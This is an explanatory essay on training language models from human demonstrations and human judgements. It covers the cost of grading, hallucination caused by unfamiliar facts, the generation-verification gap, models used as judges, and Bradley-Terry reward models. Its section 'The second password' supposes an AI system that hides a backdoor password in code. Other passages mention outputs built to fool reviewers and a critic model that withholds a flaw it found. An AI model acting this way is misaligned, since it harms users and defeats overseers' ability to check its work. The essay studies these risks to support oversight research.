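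The ratio of 3.7 is approximate because software logged the grading time, while the professionals estimated their own working time and other experts then checked the estimates. A separate summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average working time of 9.5 hours, which would raise the ratio to 5.2. A demonstration for an agent can take even longer, since someone has to record every action.

Nearly two hours is still a lot for one judgement. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that an expert who has GPT-5 do the task and then reviews the result would finish at most 3.6 times faster than without it. Because the review takes so long, this limit holds even if the model never makes a mistake.

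The judgements are also noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues had several experts grade the same work against a human professional's, and found 70.8% agreement among them. Their measure counts half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and another picks a winner, and two graders who picked winners at random and never called a tie would score 50%. A developer might therefore want three opinions on each attempt, which at 109 minutes each would take 327 minutes, not much less than the 404 minutes needed to do the task from scratch.

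A judge can also be fast by not looking closely. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI's draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two important figures that were wrong, and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, less than a fifth of the time, but misses both errors.

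### Better than the writer

People may be unable to produce the desired output even with more time. The people who trained a simulated robot to do a backflip could not have controlled its joints to perform one, but they could pick the better of two video clips. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for this difference in difficulty between producing an output and judging one.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to perform at its demonstrators' level. It maximises the likelihood of their answers, which is highest when the model gives the same answers in the same proportions. If the demonstrators answer a type of question correctly 60% of the time, a perfect imitator will also answer it correctly 60% of the time.

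A developer can sometimes get better answers from such a model by always taking its most probable one. If the demonstrators' mistakes vary enough that the correct answer is still the most common, the model is then right every time. This doesn't help with a mistake that most demonstrators make or a problem that none of them can solve. It also works less well for long texts, because two people rarely write the same one. Wu and colleagues varied how strongly their models favoured the most likely next token, and the 6-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations wrote its best summaries when it favoured that token only moderately.

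Reward feedback isn't inherently limited by what people can write, because a judge can prefer an output to anything a person has written. In 2020, OpenAI reported that people preferred summaries of Reddit posts by a model trained with reinforcement learning to human ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Reddit users had written the human summaries for their own posts, and Wu and colleagues note that these are often poor. On whole books, the best model's summaries scored well below the average for those by people who had read the text and written with care. Just over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7.

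By 2025, models had nearly caught up with human demonstrators on many professional tasks. In GDPval's blind tests, experts compared work by AI models with work by professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. They rated the output of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. A developer who paid for almost seven hours of expert work would therefore have received a better example than the model's own attempt only about half the time. That share has probably fallen as models have improved.

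The graders in these tests worked in the same occupations as the people whose work they graded, so the results show only that experts can judge work at about their own level. Experts may not be able to recognise work far above that level, and people outside the occupation may not be able to judge the work at all.

### Hundreds of writers

A large set of demonstrations needs many writers, and they don't all write alike. If asked how to boil an egg, one person might write a single sentence and another might write six numbered steps. Both answers are good, but a model that imitates both learns to switch between them for no reason the user could see. It also learns to imitate careless answers.

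In their 2023 report on the Llama 2 language models, Meta's researchers wrote that many of them had at first preferred demonstrations because of the denser signal. But they found that even skilled annotators wrote very differently from one another. The fine-tuned model learned this whole range, including the worst examples, and the best annotators' writing ability limited how well it could perform. The researchers thought that people differ less when they compare two answers. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, they noticed that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', and moved most of their effort to comparisons.

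This is one team's experience and doesn't measure how much writers vary. Judges vary too. In the book project, people agreed on the relative quality of the model's summaries almost 80% of the time, and the GDPval graders agreed less often.

The two kinds of disagreement affect training differently, though. Suppose that one demonstration in ten is careless. A model that imitates the demonstrations accurately will give a careless answer one time in ten. If one comparison in ten favours the worse answer, a reward model trained on all of them still learns to give the better answer the higher score, and a policy that maximises the score will give the better answer nearly every time. This holds only if the errors are random. If most judges share a preference for long answers, for example, more comparisons only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

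A developer can also make demonstrations more consistent by screening writers and reviewing their work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write GDPval tasks, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. In the book project, a second person often gave the writer detailed comments on the finished work. Such checks add to the time a demonstration already takes.

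### What the writer cannot know

The label "horse" on a photograph works for every program, because the horse is in the picture. A factual question is different, because the model has to supply the answer from what it learned in pretraining, and different models have learned different things.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. The technology news site The Decoder reported his examples. In one, the question is which genre Star Wars belongs to, and the answer is "Sci-Fi". A language model will have read this many times, so the demonstration teaches it to answer from what it knows. In another, the question is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called, and the answer is "Solo". If the film did not appear in the model's training data, this demonstration, though correct, teaches the model to name a film without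 knowing the answer. That habit will produce false answers to other questions.

Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained to imitate an answer it doesn't know may memorise that answer, which does no harm but is of little use, because fine-tuning is meant to prepare the model for other questions. Or it may generalise, and learn to give plausible answers when it doesn't know the correct ones. People who write demonstrations can't avoid questions the model can't answer, because nobody has a list of what the model knows.

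Adding examples of the answer "I don't know" is not enough either, because if the model does know the answer, the example teaches it to hold back. The same difficulty arises when developers use a stronger model's answers as demonstrations, a common way to save money. The weaker model then learns to answer questions that only the stronger one could answer, and to decline some that it could have answered itself.

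Goldberg concluded that questions of this kind require reinforcement learning. The model gives its own answer, and an invented answer is usually wrong and earns a low score. Over time, the model should learn to answer from what it knows and abstain otherwise. He noted that a model that never says "I don't know" can't earn a reward for saying it, so some supervised examples have to come first.

### Testing the argument

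The argument matters only if ordinary demonstrations contain many facts the model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, on 3,468 demonstrations from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. They split every demonstrated answer into single claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim, and had the model answer each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions drew a confirming answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. By this test the model knew 79.4% of the factual claims, so about one in five was unknown to it.

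Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model learns from unfamiliar examples. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. On new questions, the model usually chose correctly if the topic was familiar, but the less familiar the topic was, the closer its answers came to half B and half C. It had learned to give unfamiliar questions the kind of answer they had in training.

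They then used TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions with short answers, and fine-tuned three models:

- The first saw the correct answer to every question. The less familiar a new question was, the more often this model gave a wrong answer.
- The second saw "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions. On new questions, it said "I don't know" more often the less familiar they were.
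- The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen questions. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

These results support Goldberg's account of the problem but not his conclusion that only reinforcement learning can solve it. Supervised labels can teach a model when to abstain, but they have to reflect that model's own errors, so a different model would need different labels. To make theirs, Kang and colleagues first had to sample 12 answers to every question from the pretrained model and count the wrong ones.

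Long answers are harder to match to what the model knows. A biography may contain 30 facts, of which the model knows 18, and the right demonstration would include only those 18. Kang and colleagues thought collecting such answers would be expensive. Becker and colleagues had another language model produce them by removing the unknown claims from each demonstration and rewriting what remained. If too little was left, the new demonstration was a refusal.

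They then trained one version of Qwen3-4B on the original demonstrations and another on the rewritten ones, and asked both for short biographies of 500 people. With the rewritten demonstrations, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 56%, up from 36%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the version trained on the original demonstrations had made things up.

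On a second test, with 500 people, places and other subjects, unsupported claims fell by about half and supported ones by about a quarter. Removing unknown facts probably explains only part of the improvement, because the rewritten data also contained refusals, which taught the model directly that it may decline to answer.

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to train on answers that the pretrained model writes itself, on the assumption that they will include only facts it learned in pretraining. Becker and colleagues also tried this, using a method called FLAME, and it did slightly worse than training on ordinary demonstrations on both tests. The model's own answers contain made-up claims, which the training reinforces.

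Readers of Goldberg's post also objected that if fine-tuning changes the whole network, the model might learn the new facts, as it does in pretraining, and so would not be making anything up. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model does learn them, but becomes less accurate on facts it already knew. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it had previously answered correctly. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test questions reached 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, but stayed at about 96% when the researchers trained only on questions it could already answer.

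Kaplan and colleagues tested whether forgetting comes from a general habit of answering without knowledge, in which case any unknown fact should cause it. They invented facts about places and varied the names. Made-up names that sounded like real ones caused forgetting, which increased with the number of facts. For instance, after the model learned that "Bergadena" is in Greece, it started to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The researchers concluded that new facts do harm mainly by interfering with similar facts the model has already stored.

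However, their definition of hallucination covers only questions that the model used to answer correctly, whereas Schulman and Goldberg were concerned with questions that it could never answer. Interference explains why a model forgets where Milan is, but not why it invents the life of someone it has never read about. The experiments by Kang and Becker support the original argument about this second kind of error.

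A change to supervised training can also reduce forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving far from the answers it had given after its first pass through the known questions. With the penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by 2 points instead of 15.

### Rewards for guessing

The same reward can suit different models without anyone having to find out which questions each model can answer correctly. Kang and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), which is above 0 only if p is higher than 60%. On the same question, this reward can therefore favor an answer from one model and "I don't know" from a less knowledgeable one. The trained model abstained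 more often as questions became less familiar.

When the researchers changed the reward for "I don't know" to −3, the same as for a wrong answer, the model guessed instead, because a guess could no longer score worse than abstaining. Many tests also reward guessing, since they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common methods of training and testing encourage models to guess, and Becker and colleagues see demonstrations of unknown facts as another case of the same problem. Reinforcement learning therefore removes the incentive to invent answers only if the reward for abstaining is higher than the reward for a wrong answer.

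For longer answers, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for every true fact and −3 for every false one, and trained reward models to predict these scores. They compared three versions of Llama 2 on biographies and on plots of books and films. The table shows the share of stated facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 47% | 45% |
| Then rewards from an ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
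| Then rewards from a cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward models differed only in the answers they were trained on. The ordinary one was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, which included many true facts unfamiliar to Llama 2. It learned that unfamiliar claims tend to be true, so it gave high scores to made-up claims. The cautious one was trained on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false. Unfamiliar facts cause the same problem for a reward model as for the policy, but developers can fix it in the reward model without writing any new answers.

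In this experiment, an automatic fact-checker supplied the rewards for factual accuracy. Ordinary human comparisons are less precise. Schulman said that they reflect what sounds right, and that the people making them often lack the information to check a claim. The literature review in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on hallucination as still debated.

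A commenter on Goldberg's post cites a contrary result from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022 with demonstrations and then with comparisons. The version trained with demonstrations alone made things up less often than the version that also had reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The result comes from tasks such as summarising a given text, whereas Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model has to answer from memory.

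### Short answers and existing records

None of these obstacles is serious when the output is short. If the task is to label a picture of a horse, writing "horse" takes no longer than deciding whether "dog" is right, and two people who know what a horse looks like will write the same word.

Demonstrations are also easy to get when people have already produced them for other reasons. Kaplan and colleagues took their questions and answers from a dataset built from Wikipedia, and Kang and colleagues used existing collections of biographies and plot summaries. A bank that wants to predict profits can use its own accounts. But people only record what they have a reason to write down, and the records aren't always good. Wu and colleagues looked for summaries of whole books and found that collections from study guides typically covered only a few hundred well-known titles, 439 in one case. Reddit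 had far more summaries, but many were bad.

Gaps in the model's knowledge matter less when the input contains everything the answer needs. For this reason, Goldberg considered supervised training very effective for translating a text, summarizing it or answering questions about it.

Goldberg also suggested a way to use existing answers without having the model copy them. The model writes its own answer, a second model trained on labelled examples checks whether it means the same as the human-written one, and the result is the reward. Turning labels into rewards is useful for long answers, although Barto and Dietterich saw little reason to do it. The model is not penalised for wording its answer differently from the human writer, and an invented fact lowers its score even if the sentence around it is plausible.

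## Is judging an output always easier than producing it?

Asking people to judge outputs instead of producing them makes sense only if judging is easier. The difference in difficulty between producing an output and judging it is called the generation-verification gap. It can be large, close to zero, or negative (when judging is harder), depending on the task, who produces the output and who judges it.

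### Sudoku, primes and proofs

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve. Checking a filled grid is quick and requires no skill at Sudoku. A person only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the printed digits are unchanged.

Factoring is a more extreme case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and reveals only the product. Finding the two primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

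Mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean belong in this group, because a small program called the kernel checks every step. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) explains that the kernel either accepts a proof or does not, and that a computer can list the axioms the proof depends on. In 2026 a checker certified a proof of what many regard as the central problem of number theory before there was a complete proof that people could read.

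People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and this is easy to get wrong. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. The audit also showed that seven other theorems were false as published, usually because they left out a trivial assumption. A proof checker can't detect either problem, because it only checks whether the proof establishes the statement it was given.

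### P versus NP

Computer science has a precise version of the claim that checking is easier. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP for grids of any size, because a filled grid is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that no polynomial-time method can solve them.

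A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether essays or advice are easier to judge than to produce. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the proof would show only that some of these problems are hard to solve, but advice on whether to change jobs may take years to prove right or wrong. A problem in NP also needs an exact rule for what counts as a solution, and nobody has such a rule for a good essay on the French Revolution. P and NP describe how the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case, not how many hours a person needs for one task.

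### The case for a general gap

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, yet their assessments must carry some information, because otherwise promotions and firings would be random.

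Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours, or about 1% as long. In an experiment, committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike considers incredibly high given how little time the reviews took. But most papers get rejected, so even two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. The reviews therefore contain some information about quality, but less than one might infer from the 77%.

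The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), but lists more exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

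Wei also points out that work done in advance can make judging easier. With an answer key, grading a competition problem is trivial, and with a good set of tests, a computer can check a program in seconds. Someone has to produce the key or the tests, but can then reuse them for any number of attempts.

From this Wei derives a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable:

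- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, instead of only passing or failing.

Sudoku has at least the first four, while career advice has none of them. So even if the law is correct, it gives no reason to expect reward feedback to work well for career advice.

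### The case against

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that judging an output is not always easier than producing it. His counterexample is checking whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

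A reader of the post added an example that reverses the factoring puzzle. A person can produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two primes, but they would have to factor someone else's 2,000-digit number to check that it has this property.

Other readers replied that a judge doesn't have to accept every output that might be good. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller one instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, they can send back any program that does not obviously halt. A judge can also ask for evidence that makes an output easy to check, such as a number's two prime factors or a formal proof that a program halts.

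Wentworth answered that asking again may not help if the producer is looking for outputs that will fool the judge. He also noted that many important properties must hold in every possible case. Secure software, for example, has to withstand every input an attacker might try. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

Leike had conceded part of this when he warned that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to judge. He also warned that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

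### The second password

For example, suppose a company needs a function that checks passwords. A programmer could write it in half an hour, in ten lines that call a standard library. An AI system delivers 600 lines instead. They work correctly, except that a buried condition also accepts one particular 12-character password for every account.

Testing will not reveal the flaw. A keyboard has 95 characters, so there are 95^12, or about 5 × 10^23, possible 12-character passwords, and trying a billion per second would take 17 million years. A reviewer therefore has to read the code, which takes three hours at 200 lines an hour. That is six times as long as writing the clean version, and the reviewer may still miss the flaw.

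The example also shows why the replies to Wentworth have some merit. The reviewer could reject the 600 lines unread and ask for ten. If someone points to the condition and names the password, the reviewer can confirm the flaw within a minute by logging in. One commenter relied heavily on this difference between finding a flaw and confirming it, because AI systems could find the flaws. Another objected that the company wants to know that the code has no flaws at all. A reviewer who has confirmed and fixed nine flaws still doesn't know whether there is a tenth.

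Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that judging an output is easier than producing it with the stronger claim that judging is easy. Judging can be hard and still be easier than producing. For example, a house buyer can't inspect the wiring inside the walls, but couldn't build a better house either. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes the stronger claim to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If checking solutions is generally easy, as that claim holds, people can safely delegate most work.

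If judging an output is easier than producing it, judgements take less work to collect than demonstrations, but reward feedback also needs them to be right often enough to train on. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another post about Leike's plan, adds that selecting the outputs that look best to a reviewer also selects those that fool the reviewer.

### Time, expertise and reliability

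"Easier" can mean that judging takes less time, that it takes less expertise, or that people get it right more often. Judging an output can be easier than producing it in one of these ways but not in the others.

In GDPval, grading took a little over a quarter as long as the work itself. In research mathematics the difference can be much larger. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Some of these mathematicians had taken several days to find their solutions, and others four or five months. Thirty experts then refereed 39 AI-written proofs, mostly at a two-day meeting, spending roughly a day and a half of expert time per proof.

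Human referees therefore judged proofs much faster than people could write them, but much more slowly than a model could. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems tested, took about 40 minutes and $12 per problem. Human referees can't keep up with a model that produces proofs at this rate. In the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank page scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this made the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the test.

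Expertise can matter more than time when judging an output. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test using code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. In one example, a function calculates an insurance premium for part of a year by always dividing by 365, although the insurer uses the actual number of days in the year. If the premium for a leap year is $3,660, a customer insured for 100 days should pay $1,000, but the function charges $1,002.74. A reviewer who knows the convention can find this bug in seconds, but others could read the code all day without noticing it. Four AI models reviewed code with such bugs, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was.

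Even experts with enough time make mistakes. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI (2026) initially believed that its model's attempt at the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after seeing the organisers' commentary and further analysis. In the second round, the referees found that AI proofs often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. One proof relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved. It cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for this theorem, but the paper did not contain it. All three referees noticed, but a judge who trusted the citation would have found the rest of the argument valid.

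How much experts agree depends on what they are asked to judge. For *IMProofBench* (2025), another test of AI systems on research mathematics, several people independently graded answers to the same 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained faulty logic, compared with the 50% expected if they had graded by coin toss.

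Agreement was even lower in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), in which experts rated lung cancer research plans written by AI agents with and without added instructions for the task. On average, two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by more than the ratings of the two types of plan did. Possible reasons given in the study include poor training of the raters and plans too similar to tell apart. Whatever the reason, a reward based on one such rating would be mostly noise.

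### Models as judges

Because human evaluation is slow, developers often use models as evaluators. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works for mathematics. Three models wrote 200 solutions to problems from recent competitions, and experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. The marking took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

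The results show that a model can judge solutions it could not have written. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. As a judge of whole solutions, it scored 78%, the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5, the best judge, scored 90%.

Weaker models were poor judges because they accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54% on single steps, and the published figures imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of incorrect ones. It would reward almost any proof if it were used as an evaluator in training.

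These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better, but repeated checks still let errors through. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model gave eight verdicts on each proof. Human graders found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that had passed all eight checks and in 30% of those that had passed seven. The eight verdicts come from one model, so they probably miss some of the same errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its model grader sometimes gave high scores to solutions that looked complete, with the expected lemmas and sections, although the central claim was false.

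*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compared AI and human code reviewers on real software projects. The top five findings by Claude Opus 5 covered about 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and 64% of the bugs found only afterwards. Human and AI reviews combined could catch 82% of all the bugs in the study.

The gap between judging and producing may disappear on factual questions, because recognising the right answer often takes the same knowledge as giving it. Earlier work found no gap on a set of such questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts to control how often they saw each one, and found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will recognise its own factual errors just because it can recognise errors in its proofs.

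### Ruling out wrong answers

Some questions span so many fields that no one person can judge an answer to them. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be certain that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such partial knowledge.

Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each of which belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one option, which the researchers call a complementary label. A complementary label gives the same kind of information as the score of 0 that ruled out "dog" for the photograph of a horse, except that the option is picked at random and not by the model.

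Complementary labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy, A. Let q be the share of questions on which the model's answer differs from the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct answer always differs from it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). This gives 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore

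A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, if there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one on 270 of 300 questions, then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer to any of the questions.

The estimate is noisier than one from ordinary labels. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, a developer needs (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n complementary labels. That is 3.9 times as many in the example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

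Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, GPT-5-nano was 78.0% accurate by the full answer key. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 2.4 points for 300 ordinary labels. Adding a larger set of complementary labels to the 300 ordinary ones reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports, which the model had to sort into 16 industries. On these reports, the complementary labels gave an estimate of 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while the ordinary labels gave 19%.

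The researchers also used these estimates as a training signal. They had two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, try different ways of combining calls to a language model and score each design with complementary labels. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and sorting medical abstracts by disease. The signal was therefore useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much better full labels would have been.

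The researchers derived the complementary labels in these experiments from the known answers rather than from specialists, so every "no" was correct. Specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

People judging essays, proofs and programs rarely have a list of options to rule out, but they can get help. One kind is critique, in which a second model points out possible flaws and the person decides whether they are real. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that confirming a bug in this way is much easier than finding it, and his 2022 essay cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. Another is decomposition, in which people or models judge a long output piece by piece, as in OpenAI's work on summarising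 books. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies this to proofs, which a model checks block by block, and tests it on 24 errors that referees had found in First Proof submissions. Both can fail. A critic may overlook a flaw or not report one it has found, and someone who judges each piece separately can miss an error that is visible only in the whole, as happened with the invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice*.

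## How are rewards collected from people?

Developers usually collect people's judgements in a loop like the one in the backflip experiment, where the judgements train a reward model and the reward model's scores train the policy. For a chatbot, the loop starts with a question and a few answers.

### One click

Suppose the input is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" The model writes two answers, one recommending 12 minutes and the other 6. An evaluator sees both on a web page and clicks on the 6-minute answer. The developer now has a record of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

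For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine answers to each question at once, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ranking nine answers gives a comparison for each of the 36 possible pairs.

Next, the developer trains the reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state after the last token into one number. The model takes the question and an answer as input, and training pushes its number for the 6-minute answer above its number for the 12-minute one. Developers typically train on the comparisons only once, because a second pass tends to make the model memorise them.

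The policy then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy gradient method makes the highly scored ones more probable. The scores are reliable only for outputs similar to those that people compared, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy is trained on

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose the policy makes every token of a 500-token answer 2% more probable than before. The logarithm is then 500 × log 1.02, or about 9.9, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 1. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than that.

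As the policy changes, its answers become less like those in the first comparisons, so the developer collects new comparisons. Meta did this in 14 stages for Llama 2. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers weekly batches of comparisons for six weeks, with smaller contracts costing about $500,000. The buyer often discards much of the early batches for poor quality and hopes the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week.

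### A million scores

The reward model makes the loop affordable. With 20,000 questions, 16 answers to each and three passes through the questions, training needs 960,000 scores. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs at least about $1 in 2026, so having people score every answer would cost at least about $960,000 for one training run. Training would also have to wait for them after every batch. If the developer instead buys 50,000 comparisons and trains a reward model on them, the model can score all 960,000 answers while people continue judging.

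This works because the reward model generalises. After training on many comparisons in which people preferred the accurate answer, it gives higher scores to accurate-looking answers that nobody has judged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a developer can test a reward model separately from the policy, for example by holding back some comparisons from training and counting how often the answer people chose gets the higher score.

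Developers can also save human effort by choosing which outputs to show people. One method trains several reward models on the same data and asks people to compare the pairs of outputs on which the models disagree most, because a comparison that every model already predicts correctly would add little.

### Rewards of 2 and 1

The evaluator's click is a choice, but the reward model outputs numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

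P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%.

Training minimises −log P for the person's choice. If the person picks A in this example, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap between the two rewards in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. An unexpected choice therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one.

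The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as rewards of 2 and 1. Because people compare answers to the same question, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one question would change none of the predictions. A reward of 2 therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, and the comparisons alone don't show that it is better than an answer to another question with a reward of 1. This does little harm in training if the baseline is the average reward for the same question, because subtracting the baseline removes any such constant.

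The formula can't represent circular preferences. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three numbers can satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% split for every pair, although the actual split is 67% to 33%.

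The formula can be wrong even when preferences don't form a circle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time, whatever people actually choose. It also can't distinguish a divided audience from an indifferent one. If half of all readers always want the short answer and the other half always want the long one, the two answers get equal rewards, so training doesn't encourage the policy to find out which kind of reader it is answering.

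### Seven ways to ask

Developers can ask evaluators for other kinds of feedback besides comparisons. The table shows seven invented evaluator responses to the answer "Boil it for 12 minutes, then cool it under cold water."

| Form of feedback | What the evaluator gives |
|---|---|
| Absolute score | 3 out of 10 |
| Thumbs up or down | thumbs down |
| Comparison | "The answer that says 6 minutes is better" |
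| Rubric | "Gives a time between 5 and 7 minutes: no. Explains how to cool the egg: yes" |
| Marked passage | "12 minutes", marked as wrong |
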